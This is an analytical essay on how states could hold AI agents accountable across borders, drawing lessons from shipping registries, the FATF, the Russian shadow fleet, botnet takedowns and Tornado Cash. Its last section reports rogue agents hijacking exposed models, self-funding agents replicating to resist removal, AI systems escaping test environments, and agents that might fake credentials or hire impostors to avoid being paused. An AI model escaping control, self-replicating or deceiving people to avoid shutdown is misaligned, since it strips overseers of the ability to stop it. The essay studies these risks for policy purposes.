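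The chip controls look more practical than the import ban. If C refused to deal with foreign complaints about agents, losing its supply of AI chips would hurt its whole hosting industry, even though the reseller's server needs none. A customs officer can't tell from a chair whether its designer used an uncertified model, so the ban would probably have to cover all of a country's goods or a few obvious products. Trager and colleagues also designed the scheme for the most capable models, so its standards would need to be extended to operators and hosts.

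They took the idea from three existing organisations:

| Organisation | What it checks | Who acts on a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| International Maritime Organization | Whether states carry out its shipping treaties | Ports, which inspect and detain ships |
| International Civil Aviation Organization | Whether states supervise their airlines properly | Other states, which can restrict flights |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Whether states have effective rules against money laundering | Governments and banks, which treat business with the country as risky |

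A bad grade can work quickly, as it did in aviation. In January 2014 American regulators downgraded their rating of India's air safety oversight, which stopped Indian airlines from adding flights to the United States. India hired more inspectors and got its rating back in April 2015. Its airlines had an obvious reason to press the government, and the government could fix the problem by spending money.

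### What the FATF's lists achieved

The FATF, which the G7 set up in 1989, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. It cannot fine anyone, and much of the pressure on listed countries comes from banks, which ask more questions, charge more or close accounts. The FATF put 23 countries and territories on its first blacklist in 2000 and 2001, and all of them had done enough to be removed by October 2006. One was Nauru, a Pacific island that had licensed about 400 banks with no real offices. Nauru abolished them after the FATF called for countermeasures.

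Later research supports the view that listing changes laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found in a 2019 article that listed countries were more likely to adopt laws against terrorist financing that met the FATF's standard. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being on the grey list, the milder of the two current lists, reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Part of that drop may come from countries that were already losing investors for other reasons, but even half of it would be enough to concern a government.

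It is less clear whether the new laws work. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and sent thousands of emails to firms around the world that set up companies. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, which had been under pressure for years, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. The FATF gave the United States its lowest grade in 2016 for failing to identify companies' real owners, but never put it on either list.

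Certification of AI would have the same weakness. A small host country would work hard to keep its certificate, but few governments would ban American or Chinese models, because businesses in their own countries depend on those models. Listing also does little to a country that is already isolated, such as North Korea, which has been on the FATF's blacklist for more than a decade.

### Do the countries that use AI have power over those that make it?

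Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance* (2024), are more optimistic about countries that use AI but don't develop it. Without another government's help, such a country can punish a local business that deploys a foreign model. They expect these businesses to be numerous and competitive, so firms that follow the rules will have a reason to report those that don't. The businesses may also support regulation of the developers who supply their models, since they want safer models and someone to share the liability.

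Reaching the developers is harder. Hacker and colleagues think only a handful of states can enforce their digital laws abroad, and advise the others to form coalitions in the bodies that write technical standards, where each country usually has one vote. These votes are worth having because the standards can affect whether a company is judged to comply with the law. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a company that follows the recognised standards is presumed to comply.

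This power does little for the wholesaler, however. A can discipline the reseller but has little reason to, because A suffered no damage. D has a strong reason to act, but the agent's operator does no business there. D's best hope is that the developer sells enough in D to care about its rules, which is likely if D is the EU but not if it is Paraguay.

The opposing worry is that strict rules drive companies elsewhere. *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), published by the United Nations University and written by its head, Tshilidzi Marwala, compares AI companies to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking farther along the coast. He recommends that countries recognise each other's safety certificates if these meet strong common standards, and that developers keep auditable records of how they train and test their models.

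Marwala gives no example of a developer that moved for this reason, and the danger is greater with operators than with developers. A developer that relocates still needs customers in large markets, and must follow the rules on access to those markets wherever it is based. An operator who rents a server can switch to a laxer country the same day and lose nothing. Recognizing foreign certificates would therefore help honest developers more than it would restrain dishonest operators.

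### What governments are discussing

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), and the next session is due in New York in May 2027. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global governance mechanism (Xinhua, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, 2026). A UN panel of 40 experts warned that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's abilities (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026).

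The governments agreed on little beyond wanting wider access to AI. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights. According to EJIL: Talk!, access to the technology is the subject most likely to produce commitments. Access could still matter for accountability, because poorer countries might accept duties to investigate complaints in exchange for it and for help with enforcement.

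Britain wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI from its 2027 presidency of the G20, whose leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) sets out four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
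- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. That order is risky because Britain will be asking others to accept rules it has not yet imposed on companies at home. The Greek news site Enikos, relaying a Politico report in December, listed American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable among the obstacles.

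The four aims mostly concern developers. Quick incident reports would have helped Hugging Face, which did not know for days whose agents had broken in. But the published outline does not mention the states where operators and hosts are based, or who pays when an agent does harm abroad. A promise to answer another state's urgent request for logs within two days would be a modest addition that fits under the second aim.

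## How did the shadow fleet get round these controls?

The shadow fleet is a loose group of ageing ships, mostly tankers, that carry sanctioned cargo under false flags or the flags of lax registries, and with doubtful insurance. Iran and Venezuela had long used such ships. After 2022 Russia needed far more of them, and it could afford to replace most of the Western services a tanker normally depends on.

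### The price cap and the new fleet

In December 2022 the EU banned seaborne imports of Russian crude oil, and the EU and the G7 capped the price of Russian oil sold elsewhere, initially at $60 a barrel. FleetLeaks' *Russia's 'Shadow Fleet' Grows to 600 Vessels, EU Reports* (2026) explains that Western companies could no longer ship, insure or finance cargoes sold above the cap, but buyers in India and China could still import the oil. The cap therefore relied on insurers and shipping companies to enforce it. This looked promising because the main P&I clubs insured most of the world's ships, but it would work only while Russia needed the clubs' cover.

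The fleet grew from just over 100 ships at the start of 2022 to more than 400 by mid-2023, according to New Strategy Center's *The Shape of Putins Shadows* (2026). Russia reportedly spent $14 billion building the fleet. RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* finds that the cap became much harder to enforce once Russia had its own ships and services.

Recent estimates of the fleet's size range from under 200 ships to more than 1,900, mostly because they count different things. The *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026), from KSE Institute, a research institute in Kyiv, counts the tankers that carried Russian oil in a given month. *THE SHADOW FLEET* (2026), by the anonymous Substack author Beefeater Fella, explains that KSE includes only ships with no owner, manager or flag from the G7 and its allies and no insurance from the main P&I clubs. S&P Global (2025) sorted the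 world's larger tankers into tiers by their links to sanctioned oil. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) repeats a worldwide estimate without naming its source. The maritime intelligence company Windward published the highest figure, up to 1,942 ships, in 2025.

| Estimate | Who published it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 184 tankers | KSE Institute, for October 2026 | Shadow tankers that carried Russian oil that month |
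| 940 tankers | S&P Global, May 2025 | Tankers of at least 27,000 deadweight tons in its two shadow-fleet tiers |
| About 1,000 tankers | FleetLeaks, September 2026 | Shadow tankers worldwide, method not given |
| Up to 1,942 ships | Windward, 2025 | All the ships it placed in the shadow fleet |

KSE's figure is the best guide to how many shadow-fleet tankers Russia uses from month to month. Those 184 tankers carried 3.6 million of the 5.4 million barrels a day that Russia exported by sea in October, or two-thirds. France's defence minister has put the share at 80%, according to EU Insider's *Europe Agrees to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers*. S&P's larger total is more useful for judging how many ships might cause a spill. Of the tankers KSE counted, 93% are over 15 years old.

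### Avoiding strict ports

A shadow tanker can load at a Russian port on the Baltic and sail past Denmark, Germany and France without entering any of their ports. Foreign ships have a right of passage through these waters, so the coastal states can't detain a ship just because it looks neglected. The tanker may then moor beside another ship offshore and pump its cargo across. The second ship delivers the oil, so inspectors at the destination never see the first ship.

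Transfers at sea also make cargoes harder to track. KSE could not identify the destination of 47% of the shadow fleet's October shipments, though some of that oil was probably still at sea. China took 30% and India 15%. The largest identified buyer of crude from August to October was the Indian Oil Corporation, a big state-controlled company that has no need to hide its purchases. India had never agreed to enforce the price cap.

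### False signals and hidden owners

Crews also switch off or falsify the AIS signal that shows where a ship is. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) defines the shadow fleet to include ships that do this to conceal themselves. But a crew may have a good reason to switch off the signal, such as pirates nearby, and the IMO warns that a gap doesn't prove wrongdoing. Broadcasting a false identity is better evidence of wrongdoing. Windward detected 278 Iranian-linked ships with fake identities between August and November 2026, according to FleetLeaks' *Maritime Risk Soars* (2026).

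Even the permanent IMO number can mislead inspectors. *The good, the bad and the ugly* (Lloyd's List, early 2024) reported that a North Korean scheme had tricked the IMO into issuing numbers for ships that did not exist.

However, these tricks have not kept most of the ships anonymous. Britain has sanctioned 655 of the fleet's vessels and the EU 677. The people behind them are much harder to identify. Romi (2026), in *45 Shadow Fleet Tankers Trace to One Hong Kong Nominee*, describes 45 tankers, 42 of them already under sanctions, that all led to a nominee whom Windward could not trace.

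### Insurance that may not pay

Lloyd's List found that nearly 70% of the fleet had no known P&I insurance in early 2024, and that no court had tested the insurers of the rest. By October 2026, 42% of the shadow tankers in KSE's count had Russian insurance. A Russian insurer may be willing to pay for a spill, but if it is under sanctions, foreign victims could struggle to collect the money.

The *Caroline Bezengi* spill shows what can happen to the victims. According to MarineLink's *Ambrey Tapped to Salvage Tanker Caroline Bezengi off Oman* (2026), the tanker reported trouble off Yemen on 8 June 2026 after an apparent explosion. It was carrying about 800,000 barrels of Russian oil when it ran aground near an Omani nature reserve on 30 June. The oil spread largely unchecked for weeks and reached the mainland in August. FleetLeaks estimates the clean-up cost at $200 million to $500 million.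 The registered owner had already dissolved, and the flag state had suspended its registry over fraud.

*A sanctioned tanker is rotting off Oman's coast* (Sellers, 2026) reported on 11 August that no insurer had funded a clean-up and that Oman was largely paying for it. Three days later, *A sanctioned Russian insurer has quietly emerged behind the salvage* (Sellers, 2026) named AlfaStrakhovanie as the company behind the effort to save the ship. The salvors reportedly needed a sanctions waiver before they could start. Paying salvors does not compensate Oman, and in September FleetLeaks still found no insurer willing to cover the clean-up.

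Oman belongs to the international fund for tanker spills. But the fund pays at most about $284 million, which may be too little, and it doesn't cover damage from an act of war. If the explosion was an attack, Oman might receive nothing.

Some safety certificates are no more reliable than the insurance. Lloyd's List reported a rise in fake survey bodies, whose certificates can satisfy a port official who checks only the paperwork. Russia's classification society is real, but Windward finds that it now classes shadow tankers under other flags as well as Russia's. Its certificates are more reliable than forged ones, but Russia has a reason to be lenient because it depends on these ships for its oil exports.

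### Gabon, Comoros and the next flag

Gabon handed its registry to Intershipping Services in 2018, and by early 2024 the registry had more than 140 ships. Lloyd's List reported that the vast majority were tankers in sanctioned trades and that the registry was run from Dubai. It was unclear how much Gabon's new military government knew about these ships. The EU and Britain sanctioned Intershipping in July 2025, with little visible effect, probably because its customers had already lost access to most Western services.

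Comoros took registration back from its private operators, which removed their incentive to sell entries to anyone who would pay. Its ministers can also no longer blame a contractor for a bad entry.

Even a government that acts can remove a ship only from its own register. Cameroon expelled about 55 sanctioned tankers between February and May 2026, but Windward found at least 20 still broadcasting its flag afterwards. Others found a new registry. KSE counted 41 tankers that had carried Russian oil under Equatorial Guinea's flag since December 2025. Twenty had come from Cameroon's or Sierra Leone's register, and 12 had already left, mainly for Russia's.

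An owner who can't find a willing registry can buy a false flag. The IMO describes fraudsters who set up convincing websites, pose as a country's maritime officials and issue forged certificates (*Tackling Fraudulent Registries Together*, The Maritime Executive, 2026). Some use the names of countries that have no international registry. Malawi asked the IMO for help against such a fraud in July 2025. The IMO's list of falsely flagged ships grew from 470 at the end of 2025 (*False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions*, The Maritime Executive) to 587 in November 2026 (*IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries*, Ship & Bunker, 2026).

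In the Russian trade, however, false flags have become less common. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026) reports that the number of shadow vessels flying false flags fell from 120 to 48 as more of the fleet took the Russian flag. The IMO's list covers every kind of ship and trade, so the two trends are compatible.

### What happened when navies boarded

A ship with a forged registration is stateless, because the country whose flag it flies never granted it nationality. No flag state can object on its behalf, and any state may enforce its laws against it. A false flag gives the owner papers to show, but not the legal protection that genuine registration would provide, even in a lax registry.

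American, British and French forces began boarding, seizing or detaining falsely flagged tankers in December 2025. Sea and Job's *A Structural Shift in Russia’s Shadow Fleet* counts nine interdictions in just over eight weeks. Swedish forces seized another tanker in March 2026, according to the Policy Center for the New South. On 14 June, British marines boarded the Cameroon-flagged tanker *Smyrtos* in the English Channel (The Maritime Executive, *Britain Seizes its First Shadow Fleet Tanker*, 2026). EU Insider reports more than a dozen seizures in 2026.

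Many boardings ended with much less. In August an EU naval force stopped the *Sun*, the sixth tanker it had checked since governments extended its mandate. FleetLeaks' *EU Stops Sixth Shadow Fleet Tanker Suspected of False Flag* (2026) reports that the ship claimed Cameroon's flag and had falsely flown the flags of Timor-Leste and Benin the year before.

On 1 December Spanish sailors boarded the *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea for another EU mission. They photographed its papers, confirmed that it had no valid flag and let it go. gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) explains that Article 110 of the Law of the Sea Convention lets a warship check a suspect ship's nationality but doesn't automatically allow it to seize the ship for sanctions violations. To keep the ship, a state must also show that the ship broke one of the state's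 own laws. The EU force said its findings might still lead to new sanctions or to action at the tanker's next port.

The boardings made false flags less attractive. The Insider's *More than 100 “shadow fleet” oil tankers have switched* (2026) reports that 107 tankers had moved to the Russian flag since the start of 2025, with a peak in December 2025, during the American campaign. By October 2026 Russian-flagged ships carried 44% of the shadow fleet's oil. This is a partial success for accountability, because a known government must now answer for those ships under the law of the sea. But other states normally need Russia's consent to board them on the high seas, and Russian warships have begun to escort some tankers.

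About 40 countries met in Paris on 4 December. France, Britain and more than 20 partners agreed to step up boardings and inspections, according to gCaptain's *More Than 20 Nations Agree to Step Up Boardings* (2026). Noovo Info's *Les Européens «déterminés» à renforcer la lutte contre la «flotte fantôme» russe* (2026) reports that they also want to extend sanctions to captains and maritime services. The agreement creates no new legal powers. The EU is separately considering a ban on ships insured in Russia, but 70 of the 78 Russian-insured tankers that KSE counted in October were already under sanctions.

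### May other states ignore a flag?

A tanker that Gabon has validly registered isn't stateless, however badly Gabon supervises it. But some lawyers argue that if a flag state is plainly unwilling to control its ships, other states may refuse to recognise its exclusive jurisdiction over them. They reason that exclusive jurisdiction gives ships freedom to sail and makes the flag state responsible for policing them, so a state that rejects this responsibility can't insist on exclusive jurisdiction. The registration would stay valid, but other states could enforce their laws on board.

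The main obstacle to non-recognition is the *Saiga* judgment, which stopped Guinea from rejecting a flag for lack of a genuine link. Supporters of non-recognition reply that Guinea relied on who owned and operated the ship, and didn't show that the flag state was deliberately sheltering lawbreakers. They also argue that El Salvador's 1958 objection concerned limits on a state's freedom to register ships, not what other states could do about a flag state that refused to control its ships.

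This distinction is reasonable, but it has little historical support. In 1826, for example, Britain authorised the seizure of armed Greek merchant ships because the Greek authorities couldn't control them. Britain accepted that those authorities might be willing to, so the order is a precedent about inability rather than unwillingness.

Unwillingness is also difficult to prove, because ministers may not know what their registry's contractor is doing. Another government would need to send them the evidence, ask them to investigate or deregister the ships, and record their response. Repeated refusals would be good evidence of unwillingness. The procedure would also give cooperative governments a chance to act, as Comoros did. Without it, any navy could declare a rival's flag unworthy of recognition and board the rival's ships.

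Even a sound legal case might achieve little against ships flying the Russian flag. Russia is much more obviously unwilling to stop this trade than Gabon is, but boarding its ships without consent could start a fight with its navy.

### Which of the four conditions failed?

The first condition failed most clearly, because violators no longer had to pass the strict chokepoints. European ports could still detain unsafe ships, and the P&I clubs could still refuse to insure them, but Russia had its own loading ports and insurers, and its buyers were willing to take the oil. The Russian ports and insurers could have refused the tankers but had little reason to.

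Recognition worked better, since Western governments had identified and sanctioned hundreds of the ships. The fourth condition failed for Russia as a whole, because the fleet's benefit was evidently large enough to justify the expense. The fleet reportedly cost $14 billion, and the Policy Center for the New South attributes $87 billion to $100 billion a year in revenue to it. Russia could have earned some of that revenue by selling under the cap, so the fleet's benefit is smaller than the revenue figure.

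Someone who wanted to run AI agents outside the rules could assemble similar substitutes for far less than $14 billion, and without a friendly government, by using an open-weight model, cryptocurrency payments and a host that ignores complaints. Tankers in the shadow fleet can deliver their cargo without entering a European port, but an agent that attacks a European wholesaler has to reach the wholesaler's own systems, so the victim's side still has a point at which it can try to stop the agent.

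## What can be done about an AI agent with no operator that anyone can find?

An AI agent can lack a known operator for several reasons. The operator may be hiding, or may have died or forgotten about the agent. Someone may be running the agent on private hardware with an open-weight model, so no developer or host has a customer record. An agent might also earn enough to pay for its own computers and no longer need an operator.

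| Case | Seen by December 2026? | Who could still stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The operator hides | Yes, in cybercrime | The operator's suppliers |
| The operator has gone | No well-documented harmful case | The host, or whoever still pays the bills |
| Open weights on private hardware | Yes, and much of this use is lawful | The hardware's owner or internet provider |
| The agent pays its own way | Not fully, since known examples still rely on other people's money | Its hosts, and companies that can freeze its funds |

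Fadilpašić reported in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (October 2026) that a malicious agent was looking for exposed language models to hijack and recruiting other agents to mine cryptocurrency. Somebody presumably collects the cryptocurrency, so the agent probably has an unidentified operator.

Other agents seem to have no operator but can be traced to one. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers had linked stray agents on at least 12 more websites to OpenAI. Once an agent has been traced, its victims know whom to complain to.

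AI agents whose operators have vanished are still mostly speculative. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) calls such agents "feralized", after domestic animals that return to the wild. It cites Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 whose agents hold cryptocurrency wallets, issue tokens to cover their costs and create successor agents. An ordinary agent stops when its operator's payment card expires, but one with its own wallet could keep running without its operator until the wallet was empty, and anyone could then revive it by adding money.

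### How close are agents to supporting themselves?

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set two tests. An agent funds itself if its expected revenue at least covers its costs:

Expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + computers and storage + payment fees + failed attempts

An agent that supports itself becomes hard to shut down if it can also start copies faster than others remove them. In April 2026 Qu and colleagues knew of no agent that fully supported itself, but they thought one could appear soon.

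A developer said on LinkedIn that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. One model reportedly costs roughly $1 an hour to run in some set-ups, or $168 for a week of continuous use. The $200 could have covered the agent's costs, but one good week reported by its creator is weak evidence of a lasting business.

Other agents have been less successful at earning money. *OpenLife* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent made its first sale, for a negligible amount, while people outside the system still subsidised its running costs. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, reported that more than a dozen agents had emailed the news site Futurism in six weeks, in effect begging for money. One, called Yun, wrote that its service had received no orders in 26 days. The agents said that a company called iLands had sent them, so anyone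 they harmed would at least have a company to pursue.

In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best models could do many of the separate tasks involved in copying themselves and staying online, but completely failed its test of passing a financial company's identity checks. Its later trends report found several of these abilities improving, though only in controlled and simplified settings. These results are old by AI standards, so identity checks may not remain an obstacle. As of October 2026, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still classed full escape as hypothetical, whereas AI systems had already broken out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers.

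Even a self-supporting agent may be traceable to a person. Qu and colleagues expect the earliest designs to send part of the profits to the developer, because developers want to be paid, and investigators could follow those payments.

### Every server is in somebody's territory

Any state may act against a stateless ship on the high seas, and the ship is in one place. An agent's copies, by contrast, run on servers, nearly all of which are inside some country. Each country can stop the copies in its own territory without another country's permission, but under the rule from the *Lotus* case it needs consent to stop copies abroad. Several governments therefore have authority over an agent with no operator, but each can remove only some of its copies.

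An invented example shows why one uncooperative country matters. Suppose an agent has 1,000 copies in countries where hosts remove 30% of them a day and copying adds 20%. The total falls by 10% a day, leaving about 42 after 30 days. Another 50 copies are in a country where hosts remove only 10% a day, so their number grows by 10% a day and reaches about 870 in the same period. If each copy costs $1 an hour to run, the agent would have to pay nearly $21,000 a day for those 870, so cutting off its money could work where hosts won't help.

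### Botnets often came back

A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have hijacked and control remotely. Botnets are the closest precedent for an agent with many copies, because police have had to deal with hijacked computers in many countries, often with the operator in a country that won't extradite.

| Botnet | Takedown | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Kelihos | September 2011 | New version by January 2012 |
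| Gameover Zeus | June 2014 | New version in July 2014 |
| Emotet | January 2021 | November 2021 |
| Qakbot | August 2023 | Small campaigns in December 2023 |

All four botnets returned within a year. These are famous cases, not a random sample, so they don't show how often botnets return in general. But the takedowns shared an obvious weakness in that the authorities seized servers while people who had the code and knew how to use it remained free. Kelihos came back more than once and ended only in 2017, after Spanish police arrested its Russian operator, Peter Levashov, in Barcelona.

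The takedowns still did some good. Emotet was out of action for almost ten months, and American authorities seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency from Qakbot's operators. The FBI also took over Qakbot's control system and used it to send infected computers a program that disconnected them from the botnet. It had identified more than 700,000 infected machines, about 200,000 of them in the United States. Seven countries took part in the operation, but some of the infected machines were presumably in other countries. Governments evidently tolerate some interference with computers on their territory when it removes an infection and does no damage.

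A hidden operator could rebuild a network of agents in the same way. An abandoned agent has nobody to rebuild it, so a single takedown might be enough. But if the agent could copy itself, missing even one copy might undo the takedown, and police would have no operator like Levashov to arrest.

### Tornado Cash and code that nobody controls

In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes many people's cryptocurrency to hide who paid whom. North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen coins. Its core was a set of smart contracts (programs on a blockchain) that its developers had deliberately made impossible to change or remove. The sanctions barred Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash and listed its website and certain wallet addresses, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2024). Six users sued to challenge the sanctions.

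The district court found for the Treasury. As the law firm BCLP explains, the judge deferred to the Treasury's definition of property and held that the organisation behind Tornado Cash had an interest in the contracts because they earned it revenue. In November 2024 an appeals court reversed that decision in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The court reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that nobody can own a program that nobody can alter or remove. 600 Camp's *What is "property"?* (2024) notes that this applied even to the program's creators. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

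While they lasted, the sanctions made the contracts harder and riskier to use, although the contracts kept running. Circle, which issues digital tokens worth a dollar each, froze about $75,000 at the listed addresses, and the code-sharing site GitHub removed the project's code.

*Van Loon* would probably not protect most AI agents. The ruling concerned one sanctions law and programs that nobody could change, whereas a host can switch off the server an agent runs on. Even if a court decided that an agent's code isn't property, the coins in its wallet and its prepaid server time probably would be. The ruling would matter more for an agent that generates its own keys inside a sealed part of a chip, where even the person who launched it can't read them. Congress could close that gap by letting the Treasury forbid dealings with a program even if nobody owns it.

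Prosecutors can also charge the people who keep a service going. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, a founder of Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on two other charges. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, explain that the legal argument in such cases depends on operating the service, not on having written code that nobody can change. They ask who the operator would be if an agent set up and ran the service itself.

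### Do open weights put agents beyond reach?

One view is that open-weight models weaken control through developers and hosts, since an operator who also owns the hardware needs neither. Qu and colleagues argue that central control can make self-supporting agents rarer but can't eliminate them, because an agent can spread across providers and countries. Furze's *Rogue AI* mentions an Asia-Pacific government that lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents. This brief mention doesn't prove that open weights made the theft possible, since open-source agent software can also run on a commercial model.

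Arbel and colleagues argue that an agent still needs computing power and money. Criminals also seem to prefer the convenience of legitimate suppliers to running their own systems. ThreatDown (2026), a security company, examined four criminal AI services and found that they relied on such suppliers, including Cloudflare, Google Cloud, Anthropic and DeepSeek. But these services need a website and a way to take payment because they sell to the public, and a criminal who works alone needs neither.

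Each view is right about operations of a different size. Ten thousand agents need many chips, a lot of electricity and a steady income, all of which attract attention. A single agent that guesses passwords can run on a computer in a spare room, where no developer or host will notice it.

Even that computer needs an internet connection. If the pump reseller had run an open-weight model in its own office, the wholesaler's logs would have shown an address belonging to an internet provider in A, which knows its customer's name. Police in D would then have needed help only from A, not from both A and C. The trace would fail if the reseller had disguised its address, which a criminal has reason to do but a careless firm does not.

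### What can still be done

The fourth condition for a chokepoint, that being refused service is worse than complying, assumes that somebody compares the two. An agent with no operator may have nobody to deter, so the refusal itself has to stop the agent or leave it without money.

| Measure | Must the agent pass it? | Can the keeper recognise it? | Has the keeper the power and a reason to act? | Does refusal cost enough? |
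|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts remove copies | Yes, unless it runs on private or hijacked machines | Usually only after a complaint | It has the power, but little reason without a legal duty | Only if hosts remove copies faster than new ones start |
| Exchanges and token issuers freeze funds | Only if it uses their services or tokens | Yes, once investigators identify the wallet | Yes, under a court order or sanctions | Yes for an agent that pays its own way, less for one with a rich backer |
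| Recipients refuse unidentified agents | Yes, to act on their systems | Only if they can tell it from a person | Yes, to protect themselves | Yes, if most of its targets refuse |
| National cyber agencies act together | Yes, where its servers are in cooperating states | Often, if they share evidence | Yes at home, but abroad they need consent | Yes if they arrest an operator, otherwise perhaps only for months |

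Freezing funds is the most promising measure against an agent that supports itself. Allen and colleagues report that new payment systems for agents overwhelmingly use stablecoins, tokens whose value is tied to a currency such as the dollar. Circle and Tether, two of the main issuers, can freeze their tokens without the owner's key, and already do so to enforce sanctions. An agent could hold a currency that no company can freeze, but it would then need suppliers that accept that currency.

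Refusing to deal with an agent, like freezing funds, can work even when nobody knows where the agent runs. Chan and colleagues suggest that a certification system could warn people and other agents not to deal with an agent that lacks certain safeguards, as browsers warn about insecure websites. Requiring an identifier at login would not stop an agent that passes for a human customer, so the wholesaler would still need to limit how many passwords anyone can try.

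Cyber agencies are most useful when they act on the same day, before an operator or agent can move. Members of the Budapest Convention already keep contact points open around the clock for urgent requests. They could agree in advance that a host may stop a copy of an agent and save its data when any member asks, and that a court will review the decision within a few days.

The law might also give an abandoned agent a new owner. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, proposes that when nobody can trace the owner of an agent in the cloud, the first person to access it and take custody should own it. If the agent isn't valuable enough for anyone to capture it unpaid, the state or a charity could offer a bounty. Victims of later harm would then have someone to sue. But the law would have to distinguish rescuers from thieves, and a person who captured one copy would not control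 the others.

It would be simpler to prevent agents from running without an operator. Hosts could require a named person to confirm every three months that an agent should keep running, and pause it if nobody replies. This would catch agents whose operators had died or forgotten them, with almost no inconvenience to everyone else. It would work less well against an agent that tried to keep itself running because, as Hu and Fangting warn, such an agent might buy false credentials or hire someone to pose as its owner.
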